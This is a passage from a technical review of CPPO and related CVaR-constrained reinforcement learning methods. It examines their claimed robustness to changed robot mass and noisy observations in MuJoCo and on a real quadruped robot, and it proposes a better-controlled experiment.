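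The experiment minimised the CVaR, whereas CPPO constrains it. The experiment also used a step-by-step planning method that does not always find the policy with the lowest CVaR. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed this with a counterexample in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) attributes the failure to a gap between the value the method computes for a policy and the policy's actual CVaR. Neither result affects the dual guarantee, which holds for any fixed policy.

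A more direct approach is to apply the risk measure to the uncertainty about the dynamics. In the ledge example, this would mean training with many possible slip probabilities and limiting the cost under the worst of them. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this approach and tests it in environments with altered transition probabilities. In those tests, applying CVaR to this uncertainty led to lower costs than using the mean. In a coin-toss problem, the method also had a lower worst-case cost over most of the 20 stages than a method that applies CVaR at every step.

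## Tests with changed body mass and disturbed observations

Ying and colleagues tested CPPO on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The robots in Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper move on legs, while the robot in Swimmer is a chain of links that moves through a fluid.

The tests compared CPPO with PPO and three other algorithms: vanilla policy gradient (VPG), trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence of each update, and PG-CMDP, the earlier CVaR method, which adds a CVaR constraint to the plain policy gradient. Each algorithm trained ten policies per task, with different random seeds.

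### Scores without disturbance

The table shows the mean and standard deviation of return across the ten policies. The last column is CPPO's lead divided by its standard error.

| Task | PPO | CPPO | CPPO's lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,372 ± 301 | 3,515 ± 247 | 4% | 1.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,245 ± 947 | 3,681 ± 1,121 | 13% | 0.9 |
| Walker2d | 2,946 ± 944 | 3,194 ± 648 | 8% | 0.7 |
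| Swimmer | 122 ± 8 | 183 ± 46 | 50% | 4.1 |
| Hopper | 2,726 ± 886 | 3,145 ± 158 | 15% | 1.5 |

Only CPPO's lead in Swimmer is clearly too large to be chance variation between training runs. But CPPO led in all five tasks, which would happen only 1 time in 32 if the two algorithms were equally good, so a small general advantage is plausible.

Ying and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the penalty on poor episodes, which they think also helps the average. Another possible explanation is that CPPO learned faster, because the unclipped penalty often pushes the policy in the same direction as PPO's own objective.

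PG-CMDP scored higher than VPG in three tasks and lower in two, so its CVaR constraint brought no consistent benefit.

CPPO's ten Hopper policies were much more alike than PPO's, but in Swimmer the reverse was true. These spreads measure differences between trained policies, not how bad a single policy's worst episodes were.

### Three disturbances

In the first test, Ying and colleagues trained policies at the default body mass and then ran them with lighter and heavier bodies. The default mass was 3.53 for Hopper and Walker2d, 6.36 for HalfCheetah and 34.6 for Swimmer. The second test added Gaussian noise of increasing size to the observations.

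The third test used adversarial noise from the *fast gradient sign method*. This method computes how a chosen loss depends on each number in the observation, then shifts each number up or down by the same small amount, whichever increases the loss. The attack made one shift at each moment of the episode. A single shift is a fairly weak attack, because an adversary that makes several smaller shifts can correct its direction after each one.

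All the algorithms performed worse as the mass moved further from its default. Ying and colleagues report that CPPO did best overall, and that its advantage was clearest in Swimmer and Hopper under both changed mass and Gaussian noise. Under adversarial noise, it also had a clear advantage in HalfCheetah.

### A higher curve can hide an equal loss

Swimmer, Hopper and HalfCheetah are also the three tasks in which CPPO had the largest percentage lead before any disturbance, so its lead under disturbance may be carried over from there.

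If a heavier body reduced both algorithms' returns in Hopper by 40 percent, PPO would fall from 2,726 to 1,636 and CPPO from 3,145 to 1,887. CPPO's curve would still be higher, although both policies would be equally fragile in relative terms. CPPO would lose more in absolute terms (1,258 against 1,090), and the theorems behind the robustness claim concern absolute loss. With PPO at 1,636, CPPO would stay ahead until it lost 48 percent of its return. In Swimmer, the corresponding figure is 60 percent.

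The paper presents the disturbed scores only as curves, so the relative losses can't be calculated exactly. A higher return on a heavier robot is useful to anyone running that robot, but it is evidence of robustness only if the loss is also smaller.

The curves for VPG and PG-CMDP stayed nearly flat, but their scores were low to begin with. In Ant, VPG scored 13 and PG-CMDP scored 7.

The results don't include the achieved CVaR or the value function range, so they can't show whether CPPO improved the tail more than the average. They also don't include an ablation, a test that removes one part of an algorithm at a time. CPPO differs from PPO in its threshold, multiplier, moving limit and unclipped penalty, so comparing the two can't show which of these helped.

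When Hou and colleagues removed the disagreement penalty from BCPPO, the mean CVaR fell from 0.414 to 0.356 in Button but rose from 0.515 to 0.550 in Push. Both differences were small compared with the variation between seeds.

### A second test of CPPO

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* includes an independent test of CPPO. All policies trained for 1.5 million steps, with five runs per algorithm. CPPO used its published code, while PPO came from Stable-Baselines3, a separate and well-tuned library. The table gives returns under normal physics, with standard errors:

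| Task | PPO | CPPO | PPO with varied physics | PolyGRAD | AD-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,999 ± 432 | 2,596 ± 298 | 2,316 ± 482 | 3,347 ± 52 | 3,280 ± 14 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,408 ± 546 | 2,173 ± 423 | 2,429 ± 559 | 3,879 ± 626 | 4,126 ± 247 |
| Walker | 1,894 ± 349 | 2,164 ± 511 | 2,385 ± 589 | 3,489 ± 457 | 4,358 ± 187 |

CPPO scored below PPO in Hopper and HalfCheetah and in two simpler tasks, Reacher and InvertedPendulum. None of the differences was larger than 1.4 standard errors, so the test neither confirms nor rules out a modest advantage for CPPO. The test did not include Swimmer, the only task where CPPO had a clear lead.

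The experimenters then changed mass, friction, gravity or motor strength, depending on the task. They describe PPO and TRPO as surprisingly stable and mention no robustness advantage for CPPO. These results are also available only as curves.

The last two columns of the table are more informative about tail training. PolyGRAD trains a policy on short artificial episodes from a *diffusion model*, a network that generates data by gradually removing noise. AD-RRL, the paper's own algorithm, steers this model towards episodes with low returns, and the dual form of CVaR limits how strongly it can do so.

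In Hopper, PolyGRAD scored slightly higher than AD-RRL under normal physics but lost more when the physics changed, so a higher starting score can't explain AD-RRL's better result under disturbance. The comparison supports training on bad episodes, but these were artificial and could depart from the simulator's real dynamics, a source of variation that CPPO lacks.

MuJoCo's standard tasks contain so little randomness that the experiments in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) added random noise to the rewards. CPPO's worst training episodes never include a heavier robot.

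### A four-legged robot outside the simulator

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) develops the later algorithm most similar to CPPO, for use on a four-legged robot. The algorithm keeps CPPO's learned threshold and multiplier but clips the penalty the same way PPO clips its objective. It also uses a value function to estimate the return of unfinished episodes, so training doesn't have to wait for episodes to end.

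With ε = 0.25, the new algorithm learned more slowly than PPO at first but ended with a similar return in the training environment. CPPO was unstable and converged more slowly.

Zeng and Dixit then trained policies with five tail fractions and compared them with PPO in eight changed environments. They trained ten policies per setting and ran each in 1,000 parallel simulations.

| Changed environments | Best policy |
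|---|---|
| Drifting noise in speed readings, delayed commands, rough ground, random pushes | Small tail fractions |
| Changed friction, outdated observations | ε = 0.25 |
| Changed joint gain, 20-degree slope | PPO |

The policy with ε = 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's mean return and CVaR, both with drifting noise and with delayed commands. This advantage applies to only two of the eight unseen environments, but the paper's abstract describes it as if it applied to unseen environments in general.

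Zeng and Dixit suggest that PPO won in the last two environments because they were closest to the training conditions. This is doubtful because training took place on flat ground, and the joint gain varied from 22 to 27 in training but from 10 to 50 in the test.

These tests are better evidence for a CVaR constraint than the original CPPO tests, especially for ε = 0.25, where the constrained policy and PPO had similar returns before the disturbance. But the training environment already varied the joint gain and damping and added sensor noise, so bad episodes could include unfavourable physics. The limit also changed during training, as in CPPO. No version penalised the average cost instead of the tail, so adding a penalty term might have helped even if it didn't target the tail.

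On a real Unitree Go2 robot, the constrained policies fell less often than PPO, but caution had a price:

| Policy | Success on a ramp | Success on artificial grass | Reward per second on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05 | 55% | 85% | 1.01 |
| ε = 0.25 | 70% | 60% | 1.14 |
| PPO | 30% | 55% | 1.09 |

The grass hid soft cones that could trap a foot. In a separate demonstration at full speed, the ε = 0.05 policy stopped advancing when a cone trapped a foot, and it also failed to advance up the ramp. Some of its stability therefore came from moving less.

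Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per policy and environment, but 15 trials cannot produce success rates of 30, 55, 70 or 85 percent, which would be possible with 20. The samples are small either way, and the ramp result is the more convincing of the two because the gap is larger.

### Taking the tail over many simulators

A policy can also train on many versions of a robot, so that its worst episodes include the versions it handles badly. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) did this for Hopper and HalfCheetah. In each round, the algorithm draws 240 simulators with different body mass, friction, joint damping and inertia, and runs one episode in each. It then updates the policy using only the worst fraction ε of these episodes. With ε = 0.1, this gives 24 tail episodes per round, far more than in most of the PPO experiments discussed earlier.

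The method maximises the tail return and has no cost limit. Its main value here is that Rajeswaran and colleagues also tested its two ingredients separately. The table shows returns in Hopper across a grid of physical settings:

| Training | Mean | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| Many simulators, all episodes | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Many simulators, worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
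| Many simulators, worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Varying the simulator nearly doubled the mean return, even when the algorithm used all episodes. Concentrating on the worst 10 percent of episodes then more than doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the mean by only 5 percent. Larger tail fractions helped much less, and with ε = 0.4 or 0.5 the 10th percentile was slightly lower than when the algorithm used all episodes. The table doesn't include variation between training runs, so small differences may be noise.

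The dual form of CVaR explains why the tail is more useful here. With ε = 0.1, a limit on CVaR also limits the mean cost over any group of robots that makes up at least a tenth of the training range. The limit therefore covers the heaviest tenth of robots in that range as a group, but not robots outside the range.

Policies can do well at body masses they were not trained on. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a policy with varied friction, damping and inertia but kept the torso mass at 6. The policy handled a broad range of other masses, although less well than one trained with varied mass.

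Training on varied physics does not always work so well. In the more recent comparison that included CPPO, PPO trained on varied physics had a lower return than ordinary PPO in Hopper, and AD-RRL was more robust across the tasks. Hopper's mass varied widely in training, from 0.5 to 6.5, and the varied-physics version of PPO maximised the average return over that range.

Two newer papers also separate the effect of varied dynamics from that of the risk measure. In *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, accounting for uncertainty about the dynamics helped even when the method averaged over that uncertainty instead of applying CVaR to it. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost during an episode, not the CVaR. In HalfCheetah, its method trained with disturbed dynamics and got less reward in training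 than the alternatives, including a version without disturbances. When tested under disturbed dynamics, it stayed within the limit and got the most reward. The test disturbance was smaller than the training disturbance, so this does not show robustness beyond the training range.

### An experiment that would isolate the constraint

A fair test of CPPO needs to compare PPO, PPO with a CVaR constraint, and PPO with a constraint on the expected cost, all with the same code and settings. The third would differ from the second only in using the whole episode cost in place of the hinge penalty. Because CPPO's cost is the negative return, this control only gives more weight to the average return. If it is as robust as the CVaR version, CPPO's benefit does not come from constraining the tail of the cost distribution.

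Each algorithm should train once with a single body mass and once with a range of masses, which gives six combinations. The CVaR limit should stay fixed throughout training and be strict enough that ordinary PPO breaks it. Otherwise the multiplier could fall to zero, and the CVaR version would become ordinary PPO.

The experimenter would remove the head start in undisturbed return by saving policies throughout training and comparing those with the same return, say 2,700 in Hopper, measured over 1,000 fresh episodes. Policies that reach this return at different times may differ in other ways, so the experimenter should also report the number of training steps and how random each policy's actions are. The main result would be the loss of return at each new mass. The achieved CVaR and the range of values across visited states would show whether the constraint worked as intended.

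Ten seeds are too few for this. If the returns vary between seeds as much as PPO's did in Hopper, a comparison of ten policies with ten others has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1,100 or more. Matching the undisturbed returns should reduce this variation, and running more seeds is practical. In the independent test, a CPPO or PPO run of 1.5 million steps took about half an hour on a laptop, so fifty seeds for each of the six combinations would take about 150 hours, plus evaluation time.

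If the CVaR version loses less than the expected-cost version even after training with a single mass, that would support the original claim. If it loses less only after training with many masses, the protection depends on varied dynamics in the training data.
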